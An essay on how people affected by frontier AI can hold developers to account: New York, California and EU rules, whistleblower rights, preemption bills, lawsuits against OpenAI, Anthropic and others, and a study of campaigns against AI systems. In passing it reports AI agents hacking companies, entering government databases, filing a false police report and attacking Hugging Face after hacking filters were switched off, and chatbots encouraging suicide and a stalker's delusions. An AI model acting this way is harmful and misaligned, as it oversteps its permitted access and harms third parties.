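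New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It resembles SB 53, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 adds an audit requirement from 2028. That would make outside checks mandatory instead of voluntary, though people outside the company would still need to see the results and be able to act on them.

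California legislators have also proposed rules for the auditors. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would give a developer a defence against some claims for injury or damage, so a victim could lose their case because of an auditor's mistake. AB 1405, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct, but affected people could not use it to complain about a developer's model.

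The main laws compare as follows:

| Law | Whom the developer must inform | Who may complain | Must the authority answer? | Who may sue | What can be ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for models | The AI Office, downstream companies and, on training data, the public | Downstream providers | No duty to give them a decision | Approved consumer organisations, if consumers' interests are harmed | Documents, access, risk reduction, withdrawal and fines |
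| EU rules for developers' own systems | Users, that they are dealing with AI; for high-risk systems, the AI Office about serious incidents | Anyone | Only a national regulator is owed a reasoned reply | Approved consumer organisations, on the same condition | Inspections, corrections, withdrawal, fines and daily penalties |
| California's SB 53 | The public about safety frameworks; the state about incidents and internal risks | Anyone may report an incident | No | The attorney general; safety employees over retaliation | Penalties up to $1 million per violation; protection for the employee |
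| New York's RAISE Act | The public about safety frameworks; the state about incidents | No complaint gives the complainant a right to a ruling | No | The attorney general | Penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million |

### What an employee can do that a victim cannot

The main individual right in these laws belongs to people who work for developers. In November 2025, the European Commission opened a channel through which employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management can anonymously report suspected breaches, including breaches of the model rules (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can answer follow-up questions and track the report's progress through a secure inbox (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

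Whistleblowers also have a stronger right to a response than affected people do. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act, and requires authorities to give them feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. If a contractor reports that a developer hid an intrusion, the authority must tell the contractor what it is doing about it, but it has no such duty to the organisation whose systems the agent entered.

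SB 53 creates a similar imbalance in California. It bars developers from silencing or punishing "covered employees" who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation or a serious danger to the public. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the employee monthly updates on the investigation. Employees who face retaliation can sue, ask the court for a temporary order, and recover legal fees if they win.

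These rights matter because outsiders often cannot tell that anything is wrong. A safety engineer may know that a manager ignored a failed test, while the people at risk see only a reassuring system card. An attorney general who receives the engineer's report can demand documents that the engineer could not safely take home.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an accountant who noticed an altered report would need to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators removed contractors from the bill. It also doesn't cover METR's six evaluators at Anthropic, because they aren't Anthropic employees, though they have much the same access as its staff.

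SB 53 would also have been of limited use to the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed. They were probably covered employees, but the law does not list outside evaluators such as METR among those to whom employees may make protected disclosures. Korbak would have had a stronger claim for reporting a danger to the attorney general than for talking to METR.

Even strong whistleblower protections cover only the employee's job and don't entitle the employee to a ruling on the model. The employee can bring facts to an authority, which then decides whether to use them. People outside the company have no control over whether an employee speaks or an official acts, but they depend on both.

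### When one office decides

When only one office may enforce a law, breaches have consequences only if that office chooses to pursue them. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, but his office would not say whether it was investigating the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The case may have been weak, or the office may have had a more urgent one.

Budgets also affect these choices. A case about a frontier model may need lawyers, computer scientists and several years of work, while the developer can spend heavily on its defence. A cautious attorney general might prefer ten cases against ordinary fraudsters to one uncertain case against OpenAI. That could be a sensible use of public money, but it could also leave the people harmed by a model without a remedy.

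Enforcers also face political pressure. State attorneys general usually have to win elections. The Commission has to consider relations with non-EU governments, and in August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A decision about one dangerous model may therefore become part of a trade dispute over cars or steel, though this does not prove that the Commission will be lenient with developers.

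The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can also investigate developers, compel them to produce documents, and act against unfair or deceptive practices. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, Reuters reported. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) added that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Individuals cannot sue under the FTC's founding statute, so they depend on the agency to act on the evidence it gathers.

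The FTC can also reverse its own orders. In 2024 it barred the company Rytr from selling an AI service that wrote customer reviews, because the service could produce fake ones. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency cancelled the order because it thought the order unduly burdened AI innovation. People who might be misled by fake reviews had no right to keep the order in force.

### Should only public authorities enforce AI laws?

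There is a good case for leaving enforcement to public authorities. The European Commission's *Recital 162* cites central expertise as a reason to put the Commission in charge of the rules for AI models. A specialist office can apply what it learns from one investigation to the next, while a judge might see only one AI case in a decade. A single enforcer can also interpret vague duties consistently, so developers do not receive contradictory orders about the same model.

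Public enforcement also avoids some opportunistic lawsuits. Illinois's biometric privacy law lets individuals sue, and in 2023 the state's highest court ruled that a company could violate it again with each fingerprint scan. The restaurant chain White Castle estimated that its damages could exceed $17 billion, and in 2024 the legislature amended the law to prevent such totals. If every user could claim a fixed sum whenever an AI developer's safety report contained an error, developers might write less informative reports.

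These arguments support limits on private lawsuits, such as requiring a claimant to show a serious breach or denying large payments for minor errors, but they do not justify ignoring complaints. An authority could keep the sole power to fine developers and still have to tell a complainant within four months whether it will investigate, and why. A court could review a refusal to investigate without deciding whether the model is safe.

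Such a duty would take some staff time away from investigations, and campaign groups could flood an office with weak complaints. The authority could answer repetitive complaints together and reject those without evidence in a few lines. The time seems well spent on complaints from people with evidence of serious harm, because an authority that must give reasons will find it harder to drop a case for political convenience.

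Consistency is also a weaker argument for a single enforcer when that enforcer is inactive, because a public authority that ignores every violation treats all developers alike but protects nobody. Letting some victims bring their own claims would provide another way to enforce the law when the authority fails, and legislators could still give the authority the first opportunity to act.

### Rights that legislators can take back

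Legislators can withdraw rights they granted by statute, as Colorado's did. In 2024 the state passed a law on "high-risk" AI systems, which help make important decisions about, for example, jobs, loans and housing. People who received an unfavourable decision were to get a statement of reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal to a human where technically feasible. Only the attorney general could enforce the law.

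Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and urged legislators to improve it. Businesses complained that it would be costly and hard to follow. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, then repealed and replaced it in 2026. As a result, someone rejected for a job by an AI system in March 2026 could not use the appeal that legislators had promised two years earlier.

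The EU's Digital Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, some until December 2027 and the rest until August 2028, according to The National Law Review. Legislators may have good reasons for such changes, since a law that nobody knows how to follow will not protect people well. But people who expect to rely on a right can lose it before they have had a chance to use it.

In the United States, Congress could remove state protections all at once through preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law, so supporters of preemption still wanted Congress to act.

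In June 2026, members of Congress released a bipartisan bill, the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it.

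The FRONTIER Act, a narrower proposal, followed on 23 July. It would require risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports from frontier developers, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors want national standards instead of rules that differ by state.

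The FRONTIER Act would let the government license competing private auditors to check developers, and revoke the licence of any auditor whose work proved unreliable, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted this approach. This would make it riskier for a developer to choose a lenient auditor. But even Fathom wanted the bill to let the government make companies fix problems early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

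On 7 October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own framework. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, it would require independent audits before developers release the models it covers, and it would give people a process for challenging decisions influenced by AI in areas such as employment, health care and credit. That process would help a rejected job applicant more than someone who wants to challenge the release of a dangerous model.

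Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute on Cantwell's framework, argues that a federal law must override state laws to be useful, because differing state laws are costly and confusing. This is a reasonable concern for a company that releases the same model in all fifty states, since conflicting safety tests could take up time its researchers might spend finding faults. But the state laws on frontier models have much in common, and New York amended the RAISE Act to bring it closer to SB 53. A federal minimum would also reduce the confusion without stopping states from adding stronger protections.

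Having several enforcers protects affected people. California's Democratic attorney general and Florida's Republican one, for example, have both taken OpenAI to court. If Congress left enforcement to one federal agency, a president who disliked AI regulation could stop enforcement almost everywhere by appointing an agency head unwilling to carry it out. A federal law could avoid this by letting state attorneys general enforce the national rules and preserving people's ordinary rights to sue for injuries.

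Senators left for their pre-election recess in autumn 2026 without advancing a comprehensive AI bill. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

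## Can affected people bind developers through the courts?

People harmed by AI can sue under existing laws on negligence, defective products, nuisance and copyright, without waiting for Congress to pass an AI bill. If they win, a judge whom the developer cannot dismiss can order it to pay them or change its conduct.

### What a claimant has to get past

A claimant first needs standing, the legal right to bring a case. American federal courts normally require a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. A victim can therefore have standing to seek compensation for past harm but not an order to prevent future harm. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop sought damages and an order restricting chokeholds. The Supreme Court left him free to seek damages but refused the order because he could not show that the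 police were likely to choke him again. State courts set their own rules on standing, and some are less strict.

The claimant must also show that the developer broke a legal duty. Manufacturers must not sell defective products, for example, but it is less clear what care a developer owes to strangers its model might reach. Then the claimant must connect the breach to the harm. If a teenager died after months of conversations with a chatbot, his parents must show that the conversations contributed to his death, while the developer can point to other problems in his life.

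Claimants can obtain evidence through lawsuits that voluntary inspections cannot reach. During discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents, and witnesses must answer questions under oath. OpenAI can decide which employees Apollo Research talks to, but it cannot refuse to produce an engineer for questioning merely because the answers might be embarrassing. However, claimants usually have to survive a motion to dismiss first, so they must describe the company's fault before seeing its documents. The company can also use discovery to demand information from claimants. OpenAI's lawyers reportedly asked the parents of a teenager who had died for a list of the people who attended his memorial service.

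Finally, the court must be able to grant an effective remedy. Damages compensate people for harm. An injunction orders the defendant to do something or to stop doing it, and a company that defies one is in contempt of court and risks mounting fines.

### The suit to freeze frontier development

On 12 November 2026, the nonprofits Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the SpaceX division that makes Grok. They asked the San Francisco Superior Court for an injunction banning each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best current model, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). The injunction would also stop work on AI that improves itself without human oversight, as Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates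 Sue AI Industry Over New Risks* explains.

The four nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A private plaintiff can obtain an injunction or get money back, but cannot recover damages. The nonprofits say the developers are violating California's policies of promoting safe frontier AI, preventing public nuisances and protecting computers from unauthorised access.

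California courts have long let private plaintiffs use the unfair competition law to sue over breaches of other statutes that give them no right to sue, unless legislators have clearly ruled that out. The nonprofits might therefore be able to sue over breaches of SB 53, even though only the attorney general can enforce it directly. The companies can reply that legislators deliberately reserved SB 53's penalties for the attorney general, and that a statute regulating how developers manage frontier models implies that building such models is legal. The second argument is more dangerous for the nonprofits, because a judge cannot use the unfair competition law to ban what legislators have clearly permitted. But no provision of SB 53 expressly permits a company to build a model it cannot control.

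A public nuisance is an interference with something the public shares, such as health or safety, that affects a considerable number of people. In Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey who represents the plaintiffs, argues that the companies create one by knowingly developing systems that pose catastrophic risks. In 2019, after nineteen years of public nuisance litigation, three makers of lead paint agreed to pay ten Californian cities and counties $305 million. But the lead was already on people's walls, whereas most of the harm that worries the nonprofits has not happened. A court can stop a threatened nuisance, but will usually want proof that the harm is probable.

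The nonprofits cite past incidents and the companies' own warnings as that proof. AI agents have hacked private companies, entered government databases and submitted a false police report. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to Boston 25 News. Anthropic will find it awkward to dismiss such fears in court. But a warning about AI's future does not show that the next model will cause a disaster, and the incidents may justify stricter testing rather than a freeze.

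#### Standing through diverted resources

California's voters narrowed the unfair competition law in 2004, and a private plaintiff can now sue under it only after losing money or property because of the practice being challenged. The nonprofits say they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models. They have a good precedent in a 2023 California Supreme Court ruling that a doctors' association could sue an insurer because the association's staff had spent time countering the insurer's policy, as long as they had not spent that time preparing the lawsuit.

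The nonprofits would probably have done worse in federal court. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held, in a case about an abortion drug, that an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing" by campaigning against something. Even in California, a child-safety group that had to rewrite its advice to parents because of a new model has a better claim to standing than a group founded to campaign against AI. Oddly, this rule may let the nonprofits into court because of their staff's working hours, not because they say everyone on earth could die.

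#### What the companies can argue

None of the five companies had given a detailed public answer when the nonprofits sued, but some of their defences are predictable. OpenAI has argued that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. It made this argument against a Hawaii resident who wanted a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of his state until the company could show its safety measures, as he recounts in Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. California judges can similarly decline an unfair competition case that would require them to set complex economic policy.

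The wording of the freeze would also cause trouble, because a judge would have to decide whether a model that is better at programming but worse at biology is "more capable". The freeze would keep each company at its present level, which would preserve the leader's advantage, and Chinese developers could carry on. A judge who finds the companies at fault can grant a narrower order than the plaintiffs requested, such as one requiring safeguards for tests in which agents attack computers. That seems much more likely than a freeze. Lawyers were already sceptical in September about suing to prevent an AI catastrophe, according to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*.

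In mid-November the case had just begun and placed no restrictions on the companies. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reported that readers' use of chatbots would not change for now. If the nonprofits survive the first motions to dismiss, they could gain access to internal documents from five developers, which might be very useful even if they never win the freeze they want.

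### When a state sues

A state attorney general can sue without showing that resources were diverted. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, citing the state's consumer protection statute, which authorises the office to sue in the public interest. The case followed a review of the ChatGPT logs of the man accused of shooting people at Florida State University in 2025. Florida brought ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, product liability and public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*.

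On 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent third-party safeguards and approval. OpenAI would also have to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, collecting data from children under 13 without notice, and prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists the requests in full.

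Uthmeier used the executives' calls for regulation against them. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," he wrote, and he invited Altman to join the request, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and wanted rules for the whole industry rather than one company. But Florida's proposed order would prevent OpenAI from ending that pause on its own judgement alone.

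Florida says it need only show a "clear legal right" to the injunction, by showing that it is likely to win the case. A private claimant would ordinarily also have to prove that it would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction. A bigger difficulty is the reach of the statute, which describes an injunction as "effective throughout the state". In *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, Tom's Hardware doubts that the order could control development elsewhere. A Florida judge can more easily restrict a child's access to ChatGPT within the state than supervise training in another state.

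The case has also been slow. OpenAI tried to move it to federal court, and the parties spent part of the summer on that question before a federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The request for an injunction was still pending on 12 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra that month.

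Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endanger children and other vulnerable users. The states want penalties, damages, changes to the product and the profits from young users who came to harm, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Some also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

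Consumer law fits the first set of demands better. A parent who trusted a false claim about ChatGPT's safety is an ordinary victim of deception, but nobody buys an unreleased model. Suing separately does give the states an advantage, because OpenAI has to defend itself in eight courts and a serious loss in one could make it change the product everywhere.

No court had ruled on these claims when the states brought them, but Meta's settlement suggests what they might achieve. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram, which ended a trial and settled the claims of nearly every state. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) adds that Meta then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. Florida and New Mexico rejected the deal, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in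 Battling Big Tech*. Public lawsuits can therefore change how a very large company behaves, but the states negotiated the terms, and families who wanted stronger measures had no vote.

### Families and strangers

Megan Garcia's case tested whether a chatbot is a product. Her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after becoming attached to a character on the chatbot app Character.AI. That October she sued the company that made the app, along with Google, which had hired the company's founders and licensed its technology. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's words were protected speech.

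Five months later Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Other families had sued by then and regulators were asking questions, so Garcia's case was one of several pressures on the company. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle her case, as JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) mentions. They did not disclose the terms.

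A family may have good reasons to settle privately, including relief from years of questions about a dead child. But settling meant there was no trial at which engineers would have had to say under oath what they knew about teenagers' attachment to the characters, and no ruling on how far Google is responsible for a smaller company whose technology it uses. Character.AI changed its app without a court order, so outsiders cannot tell whether anything prevents it from reversing the changes.

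OpenAI faces many more claims. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 over the death of their sixteen-year-old son, Adam, who they say had discussed suicide with ChatGPT at length. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month, but denied causing his death and blamed misuse of the product. Seven more product liability suits followed in November, according to Batt and Dinçer's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025).

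In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of the cases against OpenAI, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains. When one judge handles the cases' common questions, families can share documents and expert witnesses instead of each paying for the same work. By October OpenAI faced dozens of private suits over suicides, mental health crises and violence.

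Some of the claimants were not users. In April 2026 a woman sued, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, 2026). A court will accept a complaint from someone who never opened an account, whereas Meta's Oversight Board could not have helped her.

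The survivors of the Florida State University shooting and the families of those killed were not customers for this purpose either. OpenAI argues that it is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). One widow has had to argue that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). After the claimants revised their suits, OpenAI again asked the court in late November to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

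Whether ChatGPT counts as a product affects what a claimant has to prove. Under strict product liability, the claimant must show that a product was defective and caused harm, but not that its maker was careless. In *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2026), Lines therefore pleads both strict liability and negligence. If a judge decides that ChatGPT is a service, Lines can still try to prove carelessness, though he will need much more evidence of what happened inside OpenAI.

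### The authors' $1.5 billion

Authors have obtained the largest known payment from a frontier developer to people who sued over how it built its models. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training Claude on lawfully acquired books was fair use, which copyright law permits, but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic then agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. The court approved the settlement on 20 July 2026, according to Fox Rothschild's *All Shook Up* (2026).

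The writers who sued Anthropic had advantages that bereaved parents lack. Copyright law sets damages for each infringed work, up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, so they did not have to prove what each of them had lost. The pirated files showed whose books Anthropic had taken, and the copyright register helped to identify the owners. With almost 500,000 works in the case, the potential damages were enormous. The settlement came to about $3,000 per work.

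Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to destroy or retrain any model. In October 2026, the owners of 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley sued Anthropic for $48.6 million and for the destruction of unauthorised copies, including any in its models' weights. Fox Rothschild, a law firm, thinks a court order covering the weights "would be a remarkable remedy".

The authors brought a class action, on behalf of everyone in the same position, so a judge had to approve the settlement and its main terms became public. Authors could object or opt out. But the settlement prevented a trial, where Anthropic's staff might have testified about the decision to download the books. The case also ended without an appeal court ruling on whether training on copyrighted books is lawful.

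Authors who opted out of the settlement have had difficulty pursuing their own claims. The journalist John Carreyrou opted out and sued several AI companies with other writers, but a judge ruled that they must sue each company separately, as Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split* reports. Anthropic says a group of authors who opted out brought their amended claims too late, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat*.

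### Rules that would change the odds

Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who develops, modifies or uses AI from defending a lawsuit by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The nonprofits rely on this rule, which matters most for agents. OpenAI could not escape liability for the Hugging Face attack just because no employee told the agents to do it. But the rule does not create a new duty, and OpenAI could still argue that it had taken reasonable care, that it could not have foreseen the attack, or that something else caused the damage.

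The revised EU Product Liability Directive goes further. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person does not have to prove carelessness. Several provisions make the rest of the case easier to prove:

- A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
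- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A breach of the EU AI Act could therefore help a victim even when the regulator has done nothing about it.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court can then presume it, and the company has to prove otherwise.

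American claimants already have broad discovery, so the disclosure rule matters more in Europe, where many courts offer nothing similar. The presumptions would help families in both places, because even OpenAI's engineers may be unable to explain exactly why a model encouraged a particular person.

But the directive compensates only individuals, for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A hospital or Hugging Face would have to sue under another law. A company can usually escape liability if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, a defence likely to appeal to the maker of a new kind of model. The directive provides for compensation but not injunctions. The European Commission proposed a second directive to help people sue over negligent uses of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

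In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers over defective design, inadequate warnings and unreasonably dangerous systems. Individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government could all sue. The bill would also restrict contract terms that make users give up their claims, and states could keep stronger protections. It would settle the argument between OpenAI and the Florida State University families, but Congress had not passed it by autumn 2026.

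### Compensation and prevention

So far, courts have been better at making developers pay for past harm than at preventing future harm. The authors got $1.5 billion and Garcia got a settlement, while requests to restrict the development of models were still pending. The nonprofits making those requests have to persuade a judge that harm will occur, whereas lawyers for a dead teenager's family can present evidence of harm that already has.

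Lawsuits over past harm can also prevent similar harm in the future. Character.AI shut teenagers out of open-ended chats, and Meta accepted new child-safety measures. But these changes came after children had been hurt, and they concern products whose effects parents could see. Paying for one kind of harm may teach a developer little about preventing another.

Damages also deter less when the company is growing fast. The authors' settlement was less than 0.2% of the computing commitments in Anthropic's prospectus. Compensation may not work at all for the worst harms. The nonprofits quote a warning from Anthropic's filing of 10 November that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company that could never pay for the damage has too little reason to fear a lawsuit, which is a good argument for letting courts act earlier.

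Courts can also obstruct efforts to prevent harm. AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that the companies illegally restrained competition by agreeing to slow down AI development (Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). If the users win, developers that want to pause together may need legislators' permission.

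The best candidate for a preventive order is a victim, such as Hugging Face, that can identify a specific dangerous practice the developer may repeat. California's computer crime law lets the owner of a hacked computer seek an injunction as well as damages, but Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI was responsible for a knowing intrusion.

Much of the evidence is already public. In a letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote that the company had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking and had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated. A judge could forbid such tests until an independent expert had checked the environment. That order would address the way the July attack began while leaving OpenAI free to build its next model. OpenAI would have to go back to the judge to have it lifted.

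## What have workers, residents and campaigners won without a court order?

Public pressure can work much faster than a lawsuit. When the pandemic closed British schools in 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set A-level grades, which decide university places. The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of the grades teachers had proposed, and students at state schools suffered most. Students protested, some people threatened to sue, and within days the government went back to the teachers' grades.

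Yulu Pi and colleagues compared this case with 42 others in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* to find out who challenges AI systems, how institutions respond and what happens as a result.

### Forty-three disputes

The team searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "strike" and "lawsuit", which produced 296 results. They added cases from news reports and two earlier studies, and had 87 candidates after removing duplicates. To stay in the study, a case had to involve identifiable people making a specific demand of an identifiable institution, which ruled out manifestos, academic critiques and general complaints online. They stopped adding cases when new ones showed them nothing of a new kind, and ended up with 43.

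Pi and colleagues found four kinds of challenger. People harmed by a system usually complain or sue. Public-interest groups support them, or act for the wider population when the harm is spread thinly. Unions, professional bodies and employees often object before anyone has been harmed. Regulators sometimes become challengers too, when they cannot enforce their own decisions. European authorities have fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €95.7 million in total, and it has largely avoided paying by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction.

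The institutions responded in six main ways, and often used more than one:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions |
| Denying or playing down the harm | An executive of an American eating disorder charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot |
| Restricting who can object, or where | Clearview AI argued that Illinois's privacy law did not apply to a company based in New York |
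| Defending the algorithm | Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called the A-level grading system "robust" |
| Keeping evidence secret | Idaho claimed that its formula for setting Medicaid care budgets was a trade secret |
| Conceding little, or slowly | Amazon appealed against a French fine for monitoring warehouse workers and kept up the monitoring meanwhile |

Such a response does not prove bad faith, since an institution that has done nothing wrong will also deny harm and defend its system. But even when a denial later proves unfounded, the challengers have had to spend time and money contesting it, and they usually have less of both than the institution.

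Five factors shaped the results: whether the harm was tangible and traceable to someone, how broad and visible the coalition was, how much the institution would lose by giving way and whether it had an alternative to the contested system, whether anyone could enforce a result, and how the challengers framed the problem. Strength in one factor did not make up for the lack of another. For example, a large coalition could not replace a means of enforcement, and clear evidence of harm achieved little if the institution had no alternative.

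The factors that mattered also changed over time. When Idaho's claim of a trade secret kept disabled residents from examining the budget formula, they argued instead that the state had given them no fair chance to challenge the cuts to their care. That argument won them a settlement in 2017 that required the state to replace the formula. They then needed the settlement enforced, and Idaho had still not finished replacing the formula in 2026, fourteen years after they first sued.

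Campaigners' wins can also be temporary. In 2019 a coalition of 26 organisations persuaded San Francisco's legislators to ban city agencies from using facial recognition and to require public approval of new surveillance tools. In 2024 the city's voters let the police start using new surveillance tools before seeking approval, as long as they sought it within a year.

### Why some campaigns win in days

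Stanford's hospital gave way as quickly as the British government. In December 2020 it used an algorithm to decide which staff would get its first 5,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine, and only seven went to resident physicians, the junior doctors who were treating patients. These doctors protested, and Stanford apologised, dropped the algorithm within days and had people allocate the doses instead.

In both cases, everyone could see who had lost out and which institution was to blame. Both institutions also had an alternative ready, and neither gave up anything central to its work by using it. A hospital, for example, can treat patients without a vaccine algorithm.

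The open letter of March 2023 calling for a pause in AI development had none of these advantages. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, who incorporated xAI that same month, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter started a worldwide debate about regulation, but no pause followed. Most of the harms it warned of had not happened, and it asked the companies to suspend their core work.

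In 2021, Google and Amazon agreed to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government under a $1.2 billion contract known as Project Nimbus. Hundreds of their workers signed letters and demonstrated, alleging that the technology helps a military occupation. The companies said it was not meant for military work. The contract forbids them to cut off service because of a boycott, so even a manager who agreed with the protesters could not have met their demands without breaching it. The dispute was unresolved in 2024, when Google dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins at its offices.

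This explanation is plausible, but Pi and colleagues derived it from the same cases it explains. It is also hard to tell in advance which interests an institution considers central, because the best evidence is often its refusal to concede them. The cases are not a random sample, and the researchers acknowledge that they could study only disputes that became public. A case would not appear if the company quietly fixed the fault after one email, or if the victim gave up after sending one. The share of campaigns that succeeded is therefore weak evidence of a new campaign's chances.

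There is even less evidence on frontier models. Most of the 43 disputes concern uses of AI such as hiring, policing and welfare. Campaigners asked a developer to stop building more capable models in only two of them, the pause letter and a hunger strike in 2025. In the hunger strike, the activist Guido Reichstadter fasted for 30 days to try to make Anthropic halt its work, and the press reported no reply from the company. Both attempts failed, but two cases are too few to show that such demands are hopeless.

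### What employees can refuse to do

Employees have more leverage than most campaigners because a developer cannot build models without them. OpenAI's staff showed this in 2023, when their threat to leave helped bring Sam Altman back. But many of them also stood to make money from a planned share sale. Employees can be a check on a developer, but their interests can differ from those of the people it puts at risk.

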